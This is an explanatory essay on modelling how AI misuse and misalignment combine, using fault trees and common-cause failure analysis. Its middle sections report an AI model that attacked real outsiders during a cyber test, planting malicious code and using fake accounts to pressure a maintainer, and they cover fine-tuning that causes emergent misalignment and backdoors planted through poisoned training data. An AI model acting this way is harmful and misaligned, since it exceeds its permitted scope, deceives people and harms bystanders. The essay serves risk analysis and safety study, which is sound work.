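# Modeling how AI misuse and AI misalignment interact, with methods for dependent failures

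## Misuse, misalignment and failures that are not independent

People who assess catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) usually consider one threat pathway, or chain of events leading to harm, at a time. On one pathway, a person uses an AI model to cause harm, for instance by having it help with a cyberattack. On another, the model does harm that nobody asked for. Each pathway gets its own scenarios, safeguards and risk estimate. Combining the estimates into a total requires an assumption about how the two threats affect each other, and the easiest assumption is that they are independent. Reliability engineers, who work out how often complicated machines fail, learned in the 1960s how badly wrong this assumption can be. Their methods for failures that come in clusters are now standard in the nuclear industry, which raises the question of whether the same methods work for AI.

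### Who has the bad intent

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, sorts risks by which actor, if any, intends harm. In misuse, the adversary is a user who deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system itself, which knowingly acts in harmful ways its developer did not intend.

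Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly. The reason for the harmful output need only lie somewhere in the system or its training, even if the model could never put it into words. A model that marks down loan applicants from a minority group therefore counts as misaligned. If a model jokes about death to a user at a funeral because nobody told it about the funeral, that counts as a mistake, which is a separate area of risk. Structural risks are another separate area, covering harms that arise among many people, organizations and AI systems with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues set aside both mistakes and structural risks, and what follows does not cover them either.

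It is useful to separate misuse from misalignment because they call for different defenses. To prevent misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would use them to cause harm. It protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) from theft, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for suspicious use and restricts who gets access. To address misalignment, the developer first tries to train a model that has the intended goals. In case that training fails, it also treats the model as untrusted, monitoring it and limiting what it can access.

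Each of these safeguards is a barrier, meaning that it must fail before a threat pathway ends in harm. Developers use several barriers so that a single failure is not enough to cause harm, an approach known as defense in depth. Monitoring and some form of access control are on both lists, so one piece of software or one team of reviewers may protect against both threats.

The split seems right for choosing defenses, but it doesn't show how the areas' probabilities are related, and Shah and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights. For such combinations, they recommend applying the defenses from each area, and they leave defenses specific to combinations to future work. This is reasonable advice for building safeguards,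 but it doesn't help with estimating how likely a combination is.

The two definitions overlap if read literally. When a model knowingly helps an attacker, a person is deliberately using it for harm, and the model is knowingly causing harm its developer never intended, so the incident fits both definitions. Anyone estimating probabilities needs a clearer distinction to avoid counting the same incident twice. The simplest fix is to count a misalignment event only when the model does something harmful that no one, including the malicious user, asked for.

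Other writers have noticed that the pathways connect. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) mentions cascades in which misuse enables misalignment, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse*, argue that many current techniques for aligning models plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives a formula in which catastrophic risk is a function Φ of four scores, for autonomous misalignment, misuse, organizational failure and competition. It describes the pathways as "neither mutually exclusive nor assumed independent". But the scores are schematic and not calibrated probabilities, so the formula allows for an interaction without estimating its size.

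### What independence means

Two employees, Ana and Ben, each have a key to a shop. The shop opens on time if either of them arrives on time. Over a working year of 200 days, Ana and Ben are each late on 20.

The marginal probability of an event is its probability whatever happens with the others. For Ana being late it is 20/200, or 0.10, and it is the same for Ben. The joint probability is the probability that both events happen, so here it is the chance that both are late and the shop opens late. The conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, such as the chance that Ben is late on a day when Ana is. One rule ties the three together, with the vertical bar read as "given":

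P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

This rule always holds. Two events X and Y are independent when X happening doesn't change the probability of Y, so P(Y | X) = P(Y). Only then does multiplying their marginal probabilities give the probability that both happen. If Ana's and Ben's delays are independent, both are late with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or two days a year.

Now suppose they take the same train, so they are both late when it breaks down. In the shop's records, both were late on 12 of the 200 days, so the joint probability is 12/200 = 0.06. Ben was late on 12 of Ana's 20 late days, so the conditional probability that he is late when she is late is 0.60, six times his marginal probability. These are dependent failures, meaning failures whose joint probability differs from the product of their marginal probabilities.

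An owner who multiplied the two probabilities would have planned for two late openings and got twelve, even though both probabilities were correct. The owner could not find the error by checking Ana's and Ben's records separately, however precisely. When each marginal probability is 0.10, the joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.10. It would be 0 if, say, Ben always set out early on the days Ana expected trouble. Dependence can therefore make a system safer or less safe, and the only way to learn which is to look at the two failures together.

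It also doesn't require that one failure cause the other. Ana doesn't make Ben late. The train does that to both of them.

### How engineers came to care

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, summarizes it as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The likelihood of a severe accident is hard to estimate directly because so few have happened. Analysts therefore break the accident into smaller failures that have happened often enough to measure, such as stuck valves and operator errors, and combine their probabilities. The first large application was the Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), directed by Norman Rasmussen, which put the chance of a core melt at roughly one in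 20,000 per reactor per year.

In an earlier attempt, in 1965, the Atomic Energy Commission, then the US nuclear regulator, paid a contractor to estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. The contractor's estimate was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. At the low end, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before its first major accident. This was not credible, and according to Bartel the regulator came to attribute the error to uncertainty about accidents in which several things fail for one reason. His example is a pair of pumps that both break down because someone maintained them incorrectly, whereas the calculation treats their failures as independent.

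Rasmussen's team knew this history, and conceded at the start of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study that such methods had generally given failure estimates "so small as to contradict common experience". They therefore looked for dependence at every stage. If the failure of one system would cause another to fail, they gave the second failure a probability of one, so that a single probability replaced a product of two. This often significantly raised the estimated probability of the accident.

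When the team did multiply probabilities, they gave a reason for assuming independence, unlike the shop owner. They calculated the probability of a given public harm by multiplying the probabilities of a radioactive release, of the weather and of the number of people exposed. They considered the objection that violent weather might itself cause an accident. Their answer, which is open to doubt, was that such weather would also scatter the radioactivity and weaken its effects, so the total would hardly change.

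In 1978, a review committee under the physicist Hal Lewis praised the methods but found that the study had understated its uncertainties and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error, all of which can disable several systems at once.

This work produced two kinds of diagram that became standard tools. An event tree works forward from a first event to the possible outcomes, branching on whether each safety system works or fails. A fault tree works back from an unwanted outcome to the combinations of smaller events that produce it. The third idea to carry over is common-cause failure, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines as the failure of two or more components from a single shared cause. The components can fail in different ways. For example, bad bearings might stop one emergency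 generator from starting and make another cut out after an hour.

It isn't obvious that any of this transfers to AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes analysts can list the ways a system fails in advance, which is a poor fit for general-purpose models in open-ended settings. They also find no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modeling. Few AI risk modelers seem to have applied the specific lesson of 1965. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

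### A running example

We can try the methods on a small invented case with two threats and two barriers over one year. All the numbers are illustrative and are not estimates of any real risk.

| Event | Meaning | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| U | A malicious user sets a capable model to do harm | P(U) = 0.10 |
| A | The model takes a harmful course that nobody asked for | P(A \| not U) = 0.05 |
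| B1 fails | The first barrier does not stop the harm | 0.10 |
| B2 fails | The second barrier does not stop the harm | 0.10 |

Serious harm requires at least one of the threats, U or A, and the failure of both barriers. For example, B1 could be a monitor that screens what the model does, and B2 could be a limit on which outside systems it can reach. For simplicity, each threat either occurs during the year or doesn't, and each barrier either holds all year or fails.

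The entry for A is deliberately a conditional probability. It is the probability of misalignment in a year without misuse, and it does not determine P(A | U), the probability in a year with misuse. If misuse and misalignment are independent, P(A | U) is also 0.05. If misuse makes misalignment more likely, P(A | U) is higher, and so is the marginal probability of A.

If all four events were independent, the chance of at least one threat would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145, and the chance that both barriers fail would be 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The chance of serious harm in the year would be the product of these, 0.00145, or about one in 690.

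That calculation needed only four numbers because it assumed the four events were independent. Four events that each either happen or don't can combine in sixteen ways. The sixteen probabilities must add up to one, so a full description takes fifteen numbers. Nobody has fifteen reliable numbers about AI catastrophes, and even four would be hard to get, so some simplification is unavoidable. But there are other ways to simplify, and assuming independence is a drastic one. It rules out the possibility that a malicious user could push a model toward harm beyond what the user wanted, or that whatever defeats the monitor also defeats the access limit.

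It also rules out part of what analysts mean by amplification, which is one threat raising the probability or the severity of the other. In the example, a higher probability means a value of P(A | U) above 0.05. The example cannot yet represent higher severity, because its single outcome, serious harm, does not distinguish harm from both threats together from lesser harm caused by either alone.

The two questions, then, are whether the engineers' methods can represent both forms of amplification, and how much error an analyst introduces by assuming independence anyway.

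## How misuse and misalignment can affect each other

Misuse and misalignment could coincide because some third thing raises the chance of both, just as Ana and Ben were often late together because they took the same train. They could also coincide because one leads to the other. Misuse can make a model misaligned, and a misaligned model might help people misuse AI. But work that reduces misalignment may make misuse easier, which would make the two less likely to coincide. Experiments support some of these four links, others rest mostly on argument, and nobody seems to have measured how strong any of them is outside a laboratory.

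### One cause behind both threats

The most obvious shared cause of harm from misuse and misalignment is an increase in model capability. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) traces six kinds of catastrophe from a starting hazard to the final harm, with a separate pathway for each. Where possible, Chin treats a model capability as the hazard, because the same capability can serve good and bad ends. A model that gets better at finding software flaws is more useful to a criminal, and it can also do more damage if it acts harmfully on its own. Separate pathways work well for finding places to intervene, but anyone who assigned probabilities to them would have to account for the fact that one capability gain raises several of those probabilities at once.

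Stealing a model's weights also increases both threats. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that a thief is effectively in the developer's position and can retrain the model to serve other ends. The developer can no longer monitor the stolen copy or switch it off, which matters if the model was already misaligned. Publishing the weights has similar effects, but also lets independent researchers study the model's safety.

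Rushed releases could also increase both misuse and misalignment risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect competition between companies or countries to increase "all kinds of risks", because it rewards developers who skip precautions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examine which conditions would defeat several alignment techniques at once. Their candidates include a sudden jump in capability and developers' unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", which is the money or performance they give up to make a system safe. Their analysis is theoretical and covers only techniques for aligning models, but a company that won't spend money on alignment probably won't spend much on misuse monitoring either.

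To show how a shared cause changes the numbers, suppose the developer in the running example rushes a release in one year out of ten. All the figures are illustrative.

| Kind of year | Probability of such a year | P(U) in such a year | P(A) in such a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed release | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| No rushed release | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Within each kind of year, misuse and misalignment are independent. Over all years, P(U) is (0.10 × 0.55) + (0.90 × 0.05) = 0.10, the same as before. The probability of both threats in one year is (0.10 × 0.55 × 0.24) + (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.04) = 0.015, so P(A | U) is 0.015/0.10, or 0.15. P(A | not U) is still 0.05. Neither threat affects the other, but misalignment is three times as likely in a year with misuse as in a year without it, because years with misuse are more likely to be rushed.

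The same value of 0.15 could arise because misuse really does make models misaligned. The marginal probability of misalignment, P(A), is 0.06 in both cases, so incident counts would look the same. But stopping all misuse would lower P(A) to 0.05 if misuse had been causing misalignment, and would leave it at 0.06 if rushed releases had been causing both. A conditional probability is enough to estimate the risk, but choosing what to do about it also requires knowing the cause.

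A disabled safeguard is another type of shared cause. It removes a barrier to both threats, such as B1 in the running example, without necessarily making either threat more likely to begin. The best-documented case comes from a government laboratory.

### The July 2026 test incident

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In one kind of test, a model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve protected data. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 such runs with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity, to measure the models' full ability.

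In ten of the runs, the models took actions on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the worst case, the model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the test and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

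Nobody had asked the model to attack this project, but it is less clear whether the attack counts as misalignment. The model's reasoning described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation, and if it had honestly misunderstood its situation, the attack would be closer to a mistake. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, October 2026) examines this question, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full technical account.

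Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with a simulator in place of the internet. Before the model resumed its work, they edited its summary of what it had done so far, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. When they asked the model directly, it came to agree that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 pieces added. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly enough that this looks like misalignment rather than a mistake.

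Similar behavior also appeared in a separate evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, where Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party in 60% of samples. The figure was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and at most 8% for the six other models. The low figures are hard to interpret because the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that they were in an alignment test, and may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because the model usually stated that its tool results were fabricated.

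There was no malicious user, so in the terms of the running example the incident is a case of A without U, and we can't use it to tell whether P(A | U) is higher than P(A | not U). The figure of 9 out of 43 is also not an estimate of the probability of misalignment in ordinary use, because AISI had set an unusually hard task, had sometimes misconfigured it so that the model believed there was no legitimate solution, and had not told the model to leave outsiders alone.

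The incident is more informative about barriers. Anthropic had disclosed similar events in its own tests a few days earlier, also with the safeguards off. Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that the company said its guardrails would have blocked the behavior. If so, a filter meant to stop malicious users also protects against a model that misbehaves without a malicious user, and switching it off removes both protections. But this is a developer's judgment about what its own product would have done, and it concerns different incidents from AISI's. Järviniemi and colleagues ran all their experiments with the filters off, so they provide no comparison with filters on. A proper test would run the same scenarios with the filters on and off, and with malicious and legitimate users. AISI's runs cover only one of those four combinations.

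AISI disabled the filters partly to find out how useful the models would be to an attacker, so an effort to assess misuse created the conditions for a misalignment incident. The same thing happened in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. All four took place in evaluations built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had given the models internet access they were not supposed to have. Reliability engineers would call this a common cause. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, which suggests that the behavior depended heavily on these conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security combined with two alignment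 problems, namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The incident suggests one way misuse could raise the probability of misalignment. AISI thinks the model attacked outsiders because it was persistently pursuing a difficult goal. Criminals also give models difficult hacking tasks, and a model working on one might attack bystanders the criminal never thought of. Under our earlier counting rule, the requested attack would be misuse and the extra attack would be misalignment. This is an extrapolation, though. Järviniemi and colleagues have no evidence about tasks outside cybersecurity, so we don't know whether hacking tasks cause this behavior more than other hard tasks do.

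### When misuse makes a model misaligned

Better evidence that misuse can cause misalignment comes from experiments on fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a fairly small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary programming help and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without any warning. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both become broadly misaligned after training on this dataset.

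According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), control models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did those trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate educational purpose. The code in the educational control was nearly the same, so learning to write bad code can't be the whole explanation. The broad change seems to come from learning to give bad code to someone who trusts it.

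The size of the effect varies with the model and the data. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 27.7% after fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the rate for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B rose from zero to 40.7% after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. These rates are shares of answers to test questions, not probabilities of serious harm.

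None of these researchers was misusing AI, but someone who deliberately fine-tuned a model to be harmful might get more harm than they intended. The experiments establish that the mechanism works, but not that it has occurred in a real misuse case.

Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which makes misuse easier. Emergent misalignment is a different effect that appears when the user asks for nothing harmful. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) gave their emergently misaligned model a standard set of harmful requests and found no strong sign of misalignment in its responses, although the model gave harmful answers to innocent questions. The running example counts such answers as A.

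How far the damage spreads depends on who uses the altered model. A criminal who fine-tunes a private copy leaves the developer's model unchanged, so only the criminal and anyone that copy interacts with are at risk. The damage would spread much further if harmful examples got into the developer's training data, by accident or because someone planted them. They would then be a small part of a mostly harmless dataset, which might weaken their effect.

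Dubiński and colleagues tested this hope by fine-tuning GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the prompts resembled the insecure-code examples in format, 25.0% of answers were misaligned, and the figure was still 22.3% with 20% insecure code. Models given further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples also passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained the right cues. The educational control had seemed cleaner at first, but GPT-4.1 trained on that data was also significantly misaligned when the questions contained similar cues.

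A standard test could therefore badly underestimate the interaction in a risk model. An analyst who measured misalignment with the usual questions before and after the contamination would find almost no change and set P(A | U) close to P(A | not U), because the increase would appear only in situations that resembled the harmful examples.

Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One account is that fine-tuning brings out a general bad character that the model already contained. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives evidence for this account, finding that fine-tuning in four unrelated subject areas drew on the same small set of internal patterns, which existed before the fine-tuning. Suppressing these patterns during fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced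 misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject this explanation. They fine-tuned several open models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports, for twelve combinations of model and data. They then gave the models 822 prompts and measured how close each prompt was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer prompts tended to produce more harmful behavior, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness (−1 would be a perfect ordering). Rewriting the bad advice as code, or the insecure code as advice, reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. When they used internal patterns from a model trained on insecure code to try to correct one trained on bad medical advice, the misalignment got worse. If a single bad character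 caused all of these cases, the correction should have carried over.

If the general account is right, almost any harmful fine-tuning makes the model worse across the board, and one value of P(A | U) could be a tolerable summary. If Li and colleagues are right, P(A | U) depends on how much the misuse resembles the situations in which other people will use the model, so a single value would average over very different cases. Their account fits better with what Dubiński and colleagues found, but the question is still open. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that each explanation rests on its own combination of data, models and training, so they can't be tested against one another. It also cites earlier work in which training on insecure code tended to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice produced models that make harmful recommendations.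 The severity of the harm could therefore also depend on the type of misuse.

Rao and colleagues are more skeptical that the phenomenon is robust. They reproduced it in one 14-billion-parameter model, and at first as few as 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse it permanently. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the repaired model again. They conclude that both the misalignment and the repair are sensitive to superficial features of the data. This is a reason to distrust any particular rate, including those above, but not to think the effect is absent.

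### Backdoors and secret loyalties

In emergent misalignment, the broad change is a side effect, but someone could also make a model misbehave on purpose. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes two ways to do this. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a hidden trigger, then does something harmful. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger and works persistently, across many situations, for whoever corrupted it.

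Backdoors are already feasible. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories in 2025, and the Chinese company DeepSeek drew training data for its R1 model from those repositories. The text created a weakness in the finished model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not require more malicious documents, even though they train on more data.

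Secret loyalties are still hypothetical. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf, but might acquire them soon. The July 2026 incident casts some doubt on the first part of that judgment, because Mythos 5 kept up a deception over many steps, using several false identities. However, it did so to complete a task and not out of loyalty to anyone.

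These cases are hard to classify as misuse or misalignment, because a person corrupted the model on purpose but the user it harms may suspect nothing. Under the same counting rule, a backdoor that works as planned is misuse, because the person who planted it wanted the result. It would become misalignment only if the model went further than that person intended, for instance by misbehaving in situations they never had in mind.

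This classification could mislead someone choosing barriers. A developer that watches for malicious users could miss the person who triggers the backdoor, who may be innocent. Defenses designed for misalignment are more useful here because they treat the model itself as untrusted. Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring the model in this way, along with better security and checks on training data and finished models. Safety training may not be enough to remove a backdoor. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which three standard training methods together failed to do so. An analyst who assigned misuse barriers only to misuse would therefore get this case wrong, even with accurate figures for each barrier.

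### When a misaligned model recruits people

Influence in the other direction, from misalignment to misuse, is mostly hypothetical. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system enlisting a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, but they did not observe this. The model would have to try to get its weights out of the company, find a willing accomplice and get a message to them. The accomplice would then have to defeat the company's security. If all this succeeded, the accomplice would have a powerful model with no safeguards, so the scenario leads to misuse and not just to an escaped model.

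Parts of this happened in the July 2026 incident. Mythos 5 contacted real people and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. But these people didn't know what they were dealing with, and someone who helps because a model has tricked them is not misusing AI. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. So an AI did recruit help, but from other AIs. AISI reports no case of a model seeking out a person with bad intentions, and none appears in the other 2026 incidents described here.

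This absence is only weak evidence that the link is negligible, because models that can keep up this kind of deception are so new. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents among those who might plant backdoors in other models, along with governments, insiders and terrorist groups. If misaligned agents did so, each threat could increase the other, a loop that needs separate treatment.

In the running example, recruitment would make misuse more likely in a year with misalignment, so P(U | A) is greater than P(U | not A). P(A | U) is then also greater than P(A | not U), because dependence between two events always holds in both directions. The same four numbers can therefore describe either misuse that leads to misalignment or misalignment that leads to misuse. To show which came first, the analyst needs a diagram with an order of events, such as an event tree.

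### When reducing one threat raises the other

The links so far make misuse and misalignment more likely to occur together, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for one that makes this less likely. Their argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. They call a system aligned, as a first approximation, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Someone who hopes to seize power with an AGI needs it to carry out a long plan, which will fail if the AGI keeps pursuing its own goals. Catastrophic misuse therefore requires a system that is at least fairly obedient, so a technique that makes AI more obedient reduces the risk from misalignment but also removes an obstacle to misuse.

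Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't accept a stronger version of this argument, that better alignment increases misuse risk by definition. They reply that it depends on whose goals the AGI has. If it served the goals of everyone with moral standing, there would be nobody left to use it against. Alignment also comes in degrees. An AGI might be aligned enough not to take over by itself without being obedient enough to help someone else do it. Partial alignment could also create both risks, if a system were just controllable enough for one catastrophic act of misuse and still liable to escape control.

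The tradeoff therefore depends on the technique and on who can apply it. Their main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model toward the ones they prefer. This makes models more helpful and honest, which also benefits malicious users. Anyone with fine-tuning access can use the same method to train bad goals into a model. Another of their examples, representation engineering, directly changes a model's internal activity, for instance to make it more honest or less inclined to seek power. It can just as easily do the reverse, but it requires access to the model's internals, which normally only the developer has. Research on robustness looks safer to them. It aims to keep a model's behavior stable when inputs are strange or hostile, and they see no equally direct way for it to lead to a misuse catastrophe.

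One objection is that developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, so alignment training as companies actually practice it should reduce misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that this is a counterweight, but they reply that no company has managed to prevent misuse this way, and that a model that had never learned to be helpful would be much less dangerous in the first place. The second point seems right as a comparison with an untrained model, but it is less useful for deciding what to do next, because developers already have very helpful models. They need to know whether the next piece of alignment work would add more to obedience or to refusal, which they can't tell from the general argument.

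Another objection is that a sufficiently capable AGI with the goal of resisting misuse would succeed. They answer that developers might only partly instill this goal, and might not even want to. Customers tend to dislike an assistant that works against them, and many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that humans can correct its goals. But this would also let bad people change its goals. One can also challenge the other half of the dilemma by doubting that misaligned AGI would be so dangerous, for example because the downsides of seizing power may outweigh the benefits. They reply that for a system far superior to humans, the downsides would be small and the benefits large.

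Much of the disagreement seems to depend on what "aligned" means. If it means obeying whoever controls the model, the tradeoff is nearly unavoidable. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment relative to the developer's intent, so a model that reliably refuses what its developer wants it to refuse is both better aligned and harder to misuse. The tradeoff then shrinks, but partly because of how the terms are defined. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry a good deal about developers who use AGI to cause harm themselves, which Shah and colleagues' narrower definition doesn't count as misuse. They describe their conclusion as plausible but "necessarily speculative", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

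This tradeoff is between two ways of building the model, so it changes the inputs to the running example. Representing it by lowering P(A | U) would be a mistake, because that number is used to compare years with and without misuse for a given model. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a new training technique halves P(A | not U) from 0.05 to 0.025 but makes the model more useful to malicious people, raising P(U) from 0.10 to 0.13. The chance of at least one threat in a year rises from 0.145 to 1 − (0.87 × 0.975), or about 0.152. A team that tracked only misalignment could report that it had halved the risk when the total had gone up. On these numbers, the technique is worth having only if P(U) stays below about 0.123, assuming that harm from misuse and harm from misalignment are equally bad.

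## Fault trees for harm with two kinds of cause

When misuse and misalignment are assessed separately, it is hard to represent a cause or barrier that both pathways share. A fault tree, which works back from an unwanted outcome to its causes, can show both pathways in one diagram. It can represent some kinds of dependence exactly, some only with a workaround, and some not at all.

### Events, gates and cut sets

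Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyze a ballistic missile, according to *Fault tree analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2015), a survey of more than 150 papers. The classic introduction is still the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

The top event is the outcome under study. Basic events, at the bottom of the tree, are those the analyst does not break down further. The gates in between show how events combine. An OR gate's output occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, while an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do.

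It helps to choose a top event that everyone would recognize. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives ease of agreement as a reason to analyze failure rather than success. Engineers may argue about whether an aircraft that flies slower than planned is a success, but nobody disputes that a crash is a failure. "Serious harm" from AI needs a threshold to be that clear. One candidate is the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which, as Jackson and colleagues note, defines catastrophic risk by events with more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

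In the running example, serious harm is the top event, and there are four basic events:

- Serious harm (AND gate)
  - At least one threat occurs (OR gate)
    - U: a malicious user sets the model to do harm
    - A: the model takes a harmful course nobody asked for
  - B1 fails
  - B2 fails

In one line, serious harm = (U or A) and B1 and B2, with B1 and B2 standing for the failure of each barrier.

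A cut set is any combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if it would no longer be enough with any one event removed. Multiplying out the line above, much as in school algebra, gives two minimal cut sets:

- {U, B1, B2}
- {A, B1, B2}

All four events together would also cause serious harm, but that set isn't minimal, because it would still be enough without U or without A.

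The list of cut sets is useful even without numbers. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that a cut set with too few events may indicate a vulnerability, and each set here has three. Both barriers appear in both sets, so strengthening either one reduces the risk from both threats.

If the events are independent, the tree gives the same chance of serious harm as before, 0.145 × 0.01 = 0.00145. Adding the probabilities of the two cut sets is quicker and gives almost the same answer, (0.10 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.01) = 0.0015. The sum is slightly too high because it double-counts years with both threats. NASA considers such approximations accurate when the probabilities are below about 0.1, as most failure probabilities are.

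Nothing in the diagram itself requires the events to be independent. That assumption comes in only when the analyst multiplies.

### One cause in two branches

Suppose a faulty software update can disable both the monitor and the access limit. This shared event, S, has an illustrative probability of 0.02 in a year. Each barrier can also fail through its own fault, F1 or F2, with probability 0.08. B1 now fails if S or F1 occurs, and B2 fails if S or F2 occurs.

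S appears in two branches of the tree, but it is one event. In Ruijters and Stoelinga's diagram of a computer with spare processors and memory, the power supply also appears twice, and they shade both copies to mark them as the same event.

Each barrier fails with probability 1 − (0.98 × 0.92) = 0.0984, close to the 0.10 of the original example. Both barriers fail if S occurs, or if S doesn't occur but both have their own faults:

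0.02 + (0.98 × 0.08 × 0.08) = 0.0263

The branch totals can't simply be multiplied, because S is a single bad update that can disable both barriers. Multiplying them gives 0.0984 × 0.0984 = 0.0097, which treats S as two unrelated events, one for each barrier.

| How the analyst treats S (illustrative figures) | Both barriers fail | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| One event in two branches | 0.0263 | 0.0038 |
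| Two separate events | 0.0097 | 0.0014 |

The mistake makes the probability of serious harm seem to be 1 in 710 when it is closer to 1 in 260. The tree now has four cut sets, which show why: {U, S}, {A, S}, {U, F1, F2} and {A, F1, F2}. The first two contain only a threat and the bad update, S, so the second barrier adds no protection against S.

The mistake can also lead a developer to spend money in the wrong place. Suppose the developer halves the probability of each barrier's own faults, from 0.08 to 0.04. By the mistaken method, the chance that both barriers fail drops by 64%. The true drop is 18%, because S caused about three quarters of the joint failures and the change does not make S less likely.

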